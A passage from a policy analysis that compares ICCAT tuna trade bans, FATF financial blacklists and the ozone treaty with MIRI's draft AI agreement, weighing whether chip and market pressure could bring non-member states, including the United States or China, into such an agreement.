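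Japan was the most important market for Atlantic bluefin. The United States imported none from the three states, and one person told its regulators that an American ban would achieve nothing. The regulators replied in the National Marine Fisheries Service's *Atlantic Highly Migratory Species Fisheries; Import Restrictions* (1997) that they had to close a possible alternative market once Japan's was shut. Members of an AI agreement that host no foreign developers could do the same by promising not to host a developer that another member has cut off. The promise would require little of them at first, although keeping it could bring retaliation.

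The bans seem to have worked better than diplomacy alone. DeSombre (2005), in *Fishing under Flags of Convenience*, found that trying to persuade the flag states to join had little success. Closing markets had much more effect. Some states joined, and others restrained their fleets. Hosch (2016), in *Trade Measures to Combat IUU Fishing*, reports that exports of the affected tuna from Honduras appear to have stopped.

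However, Hosch adds that the flag states lost little, because neither the fish nor the money had passed through them. This probably made it easier for Honduras to close its register to foreign fishing vessels. The home state of a leading AI developer gains jobs, tax revenue and perhaps a military advantage, so it would give up far more than Honduras did. The comparison fits best where a small state offers an AI company little more than a convenient place to register.

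#### Whether the vessels changed flag

Many owners registered their vessels somewhere else. In a later measure, ICCAT cites evidence that "a large number of vessel owners" had done so to avoid its rules and trade bans. An FAO review of such registers found that a ship with its papers in order could get a new flag in less than a day. Belize complained that owners left its register without the required certificate and so escaped its penalties.

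ICCAT had to keep adding flag states to its import bans. In November 2000 it banned bigeye tuna from Belize, Honduras, Cambodia, St Vincent and the Grenadines, and Equatorial Guinea, which was already a member. The campaign press release *Atlantic Tuna Commission Wins Major Battle Against Pirate Fishing* (Scoop, 2000) estimated that some 280 large vessels were fishing illegally in the Atlantic under these five flags. Later rules from the US National Marine Fisheries Service covered Bolivia, Georgia and Sierra Leone, and also barred fish from individually listed vessels.

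An AI agreement would need to list developers and their successor companies as well as states. It would have one advantage over ICCAT, which is that a developer that moves its headquarters still needs somebody to rent or sell it tens of thousands of chips, while a fishing vessel that changes flag keeps its equipment.

#### Whether the new members cooperated

Joining did not make the new members reliable. *Flags for Sale*, a study of 38 factors that might attract shipowners to a flag, found that owners favour states that largely fail to cooperate against illegal fishing, whichever treaties those states have ratified. The EU banned fish imports from Belize in 2014, nine years after the country joined ICCAT. It formally warned Panama for a second time in 2019, which the NUS Centre for International Law covers in *Panama's Second Yellow Card*.

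Hosch reports that by 2016 legally registered and licensed vessels accounted for over 95 per cent of illegal fishing operations in the most important tuna fisheries. They broke the rules mainly by misreporting or under-reporting their catch. The bans had helped to remove the outsiders, but licensed vessels still filed false reports. A home state that joins an AI agreement to regain its supply of chips might also send poor compute reports.

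To check catches more reliably, the International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas (ICCAT) introduced certificates that follow the fish from the vessel to the market. Under-reported catches of Atlantic bluefin are thought to have fallen from twice the legal limit to almost nothing once Japan and other importers enforced the scheme. An AI agreement could similarly compare a new member's reports with chip sales and electricity records.

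### Blacklists for weak financial rules

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 founded in 1989, sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. It has about 40 members, but it and its regional partner bodies evaluate some 200 countries and territories. If a government's controls are weak enough, the FATF can put the country on its "grey list" and agree a plan with deadlines. The "blacklist" is for the worst cases. A country leaves the grey list when it has completed its plan and inspectors have confirmed the changes on a visit.

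In 2000 and 2001 the FATF listed 23 non-member countries and territories, many of them small financial centres. By October 2006 it had removed them all after they changed their laws and practices. Later lists have also included members, such as Turkey and South Africa.

The political scientist Julia Morse argues in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019) that banks and investors put pressure on countries on the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) grey list, which doesn't require any government to impose sanctions. They treat a listing as a warning about risk and may restrict the country's access to capital. This works only if they trust the FATF's judgement and the country is competing for their money. Morse found that listed countries criminalised terrorist financing sooner than comparable unlisted countries.

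Other researchers accept that the lists kept by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) matter but doubt that they work through markets. *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do* (Case-Ruchala and Nance, 2021), a working paper, reports results that support this doubt, as did some earlier research. Governments may be responding to embarrassment, or a finance ministry may use the listing to win an argument at home. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) notes that many non-members adopt the FATF's standards because they consider them in their own interest.

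This disagreement affects who would bear the risk of enforcing an AI agreement. If investors and insurers reacted to a list of countries with weak AI controls, no member would have to cut off a developer, and the developer's home state would have no obvious government to punish. It could still sanction the body that published the list, just as the United States has sanctioned the International Criminal Court. If investors and insurers did not react, members would have to apply the pressure themselves and face retaliation.

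Practice has changed less than law. In April 2022 the FATF said that 76 per cent of countries had satisfactory laws and rules, up from 36 per cent in 2012, but that many still struggled to apply them effectively. A listed government can pass a law within months but may need years to train investigators and supervise banks. A state under similar pressure over AI could quickly require incident reporting and still have no authority able to judge the reports.

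The lists have also had little success with governments that expect few benefits from the financial system. North Korea and Iran have spent most of the past fifteen years on the blacklist. The FATF has been more careful with Russia, a major power. It suspended Russia's membership in February 2023, a year after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, but did not put it on either list.

### Conditions for success

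The coalitions in these cases had several advantages in common:

| | Ozone | Tuna | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| What outsiders needed | Chemicals, and buyers for products that contain them | Buyers for bluefin, mainly in Japan | Foreign banks and investors |
| Alternatives | Few, since members used most of the chemicals | No similar market, but owners could change flag | Few financial centres of similar size |
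| How to end the pressure | Join, or comply and submit data | Control the fleet and satisfy ICCAT | Complete an agreed plan |
| Usual targets | Mainly developing countries, including China and India | Small states that earned little from the fleet | Mainly small and middle-sized economies |

Three successes cannot prove that these conditions are sufficient. The EU's aviation scheme met most of them, since airlines needed European airports and had no substitute, and the law offered relief to countries with equivalent measures. The scheme still failed against the United States and China. The target's relative strength may therefore matter more than the other conditions.

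Hosch's comparison of two fishing programmes suggests that weaker countries face tougher enforcement. The EU had formally warned only countries in Africa, Asia, the Caribbean and the South West Pacific, 48 per cent of them small island developing states, and had banned imports from four countries. The United States had named more developed fishing nations, with EU member states making up a quarter of its list, and had imposed no bans. The two programmes also used different procedures, so the strength of the targets is only one possible explanation for the difference.

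China and India are the main exceptions in the table. Both were large enough to build their own CFC industries, and they joined when offered money and extra time. For AI, this suggests that members would have to pressure a large state and also offer it something it wants.

### MIRI's case for AI

The institute's draft agreement depends on non-members either joining or being unable to build advanced AI. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the closest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did nothing about other countries, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

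They expect a coalition led by these two countries to attract nearly all the others. The MIRI Technical Governance Team explains how it would change the choice for a government outside:

- **Chips.** Members would not sell it advanced chips or the machines to make them. Its existing chips would wear out or become obsolete, so its position would get worse each year.
- **Markets.** Members would ban imports of its AI services. This would also protect their own companies from competitors that save money on safety, and so weaken those companies' case against joining.
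- **Researchers.** Members would forbid their citizens and companies to help with banned research anywhere. A researcher who moved abroad to continue it would risk arrest, while one who stopped could get a funded job in safer work.
- **Benefits of membership.** A new member could use the coalition's supervised computing clusters for permitted purposes. Richer members would give poorer ones technical help and share the cost of monitoring.

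Another benefit of joining, according to the notes to the draft treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, is that members could make and own AI chips under inspection without fear that other states would act against them. A government that has just watched the coalition disable a neighbour's data centre would value this promise, though it might resent having to join on those terms.

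Other proposals use similar incentives. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a "Secure Chips Agreement" whose members would export large quantities of the best chips only to states that an international agency had found compliant with its safeguards. Ho and colleagues suggest making access to AI technology or computing power conditional on participation. They warn that a small club of like-minded states, though it can decide faster, may find it harder to recruit other countries later.

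If the United States and China were both members, this plan would meet the conditions in the table quite well. They and their allies control almost the whole chip supply chain, and the MIRI team notes that most other countries with many advanced chips depend on trade with the United States, China or both. In the data centre example, suppose the tenant's home state is a middle-sized economy with no chip industry. The host could cut the tenant off with little fear of retaliation, and the home state could restore its access by joining.

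The MIRI team cites the sanctions on North Korea and the sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme as examples of how the world can deal with a defiant state, but neither persuaded its target to cooperate. North Korea has nuclear weapons and is still outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Iran has restricted inspections since the attacks on its nuclear sites. These cases support the claim that pressure can delay a programme or make it more expensive, but not that it can bring a state into an agreement.

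#### A leading state outside

The most serious objection is that the United States or China might be the non-member. MIRI's plan does not really cover this case. Scher and colleagues call both countries essential and say a deal must accommodate their strategic interests.

A coalition without the United States could still include Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, and these members could in principle stop most production of Nvidia's chips. But Taiwan, South Korea and Japan rely on American military support, and the most advanced machines from the Dutch company ASML use light sources that it develops and makes in California. The United States could therefore hurt these members at least as quickly as they could hurt it. Most other governments would probably seek an exemption for American developers, as they did over tax.

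If China were outside the agreement, the coalition would have more control over China's supplies. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022, with help from Japan and the Netherlands. These controls are a poor test of whether pressure can bring a state into an AI agreement, because the United States introduced them to hold back Chinese technology and did not offer to lift them in return for safety rules. The controls have also given China a strong reason to build its own supply chain.

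#### New sources of chips

A good alternative to Nvidia's chips would make it easier for non-members to ignore an AI agreement, whereas a cheap alternative to CFCs helped countries outside the ozone treaty comply with it.

The MIRI team replies that China's progress is slow because the hardware is so complex. The team thinks that if China, the United States and its allies all joined, it would be virtually impossible for anyone outside to make the most advanced chips. That seems right for the next few years, but it assumes that China, the most likely competitor, would be a member. A member could also build up its own chip industry and then leave. The draft's stricter rules on manufacturing equipment are meant to limit that risk.

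More efficient software could weaken the coalition even if no new chip factory opened. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by two thirds each year. At that rate, a non-member with one hundredth of the computing power it needs today would have enough in just over four years. The draft bans the research that drives this progress, and the MIRI team expects that a state with few chips would need many years of its own research to make up for the shortage. But members would find such research much harder to detect than a shipment of chips.

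#### Political realism

In an online discussion of the draft, one commenter thought it politically wild that signatories could regulate non-signatory states. He also asked why a superpower would create a body that permanently limited its own power. He argued that American politicians could accuse China of trying to slow their country down if it proposed the treaty, and that even a president worried about superintelligence would have to persuade other politicians and business leaders to accept the deal before it had wide international support.

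One of the drafters replied that he had little expertise in withdrawal terms, but that the plan assumes at least some world leaders are already very concerned about superintelligence. A government could then join and get chips to run existing AI models, or stay out and either go without the chips or risk the coalition disrupting its projects. He didn't expect staying out to be attractive under those conditions.

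This is a reasonable answer for countries deciding whether to join an existing coalition. It does not explain why the United States and China would found one, since nobody could yet deny them chips. Only their own fear of superintelligence, or of each other's progress, could bring them in. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will does not exist and propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. These take time, and the coalition's control over chips may weaken while governments are still learning to trust one another.
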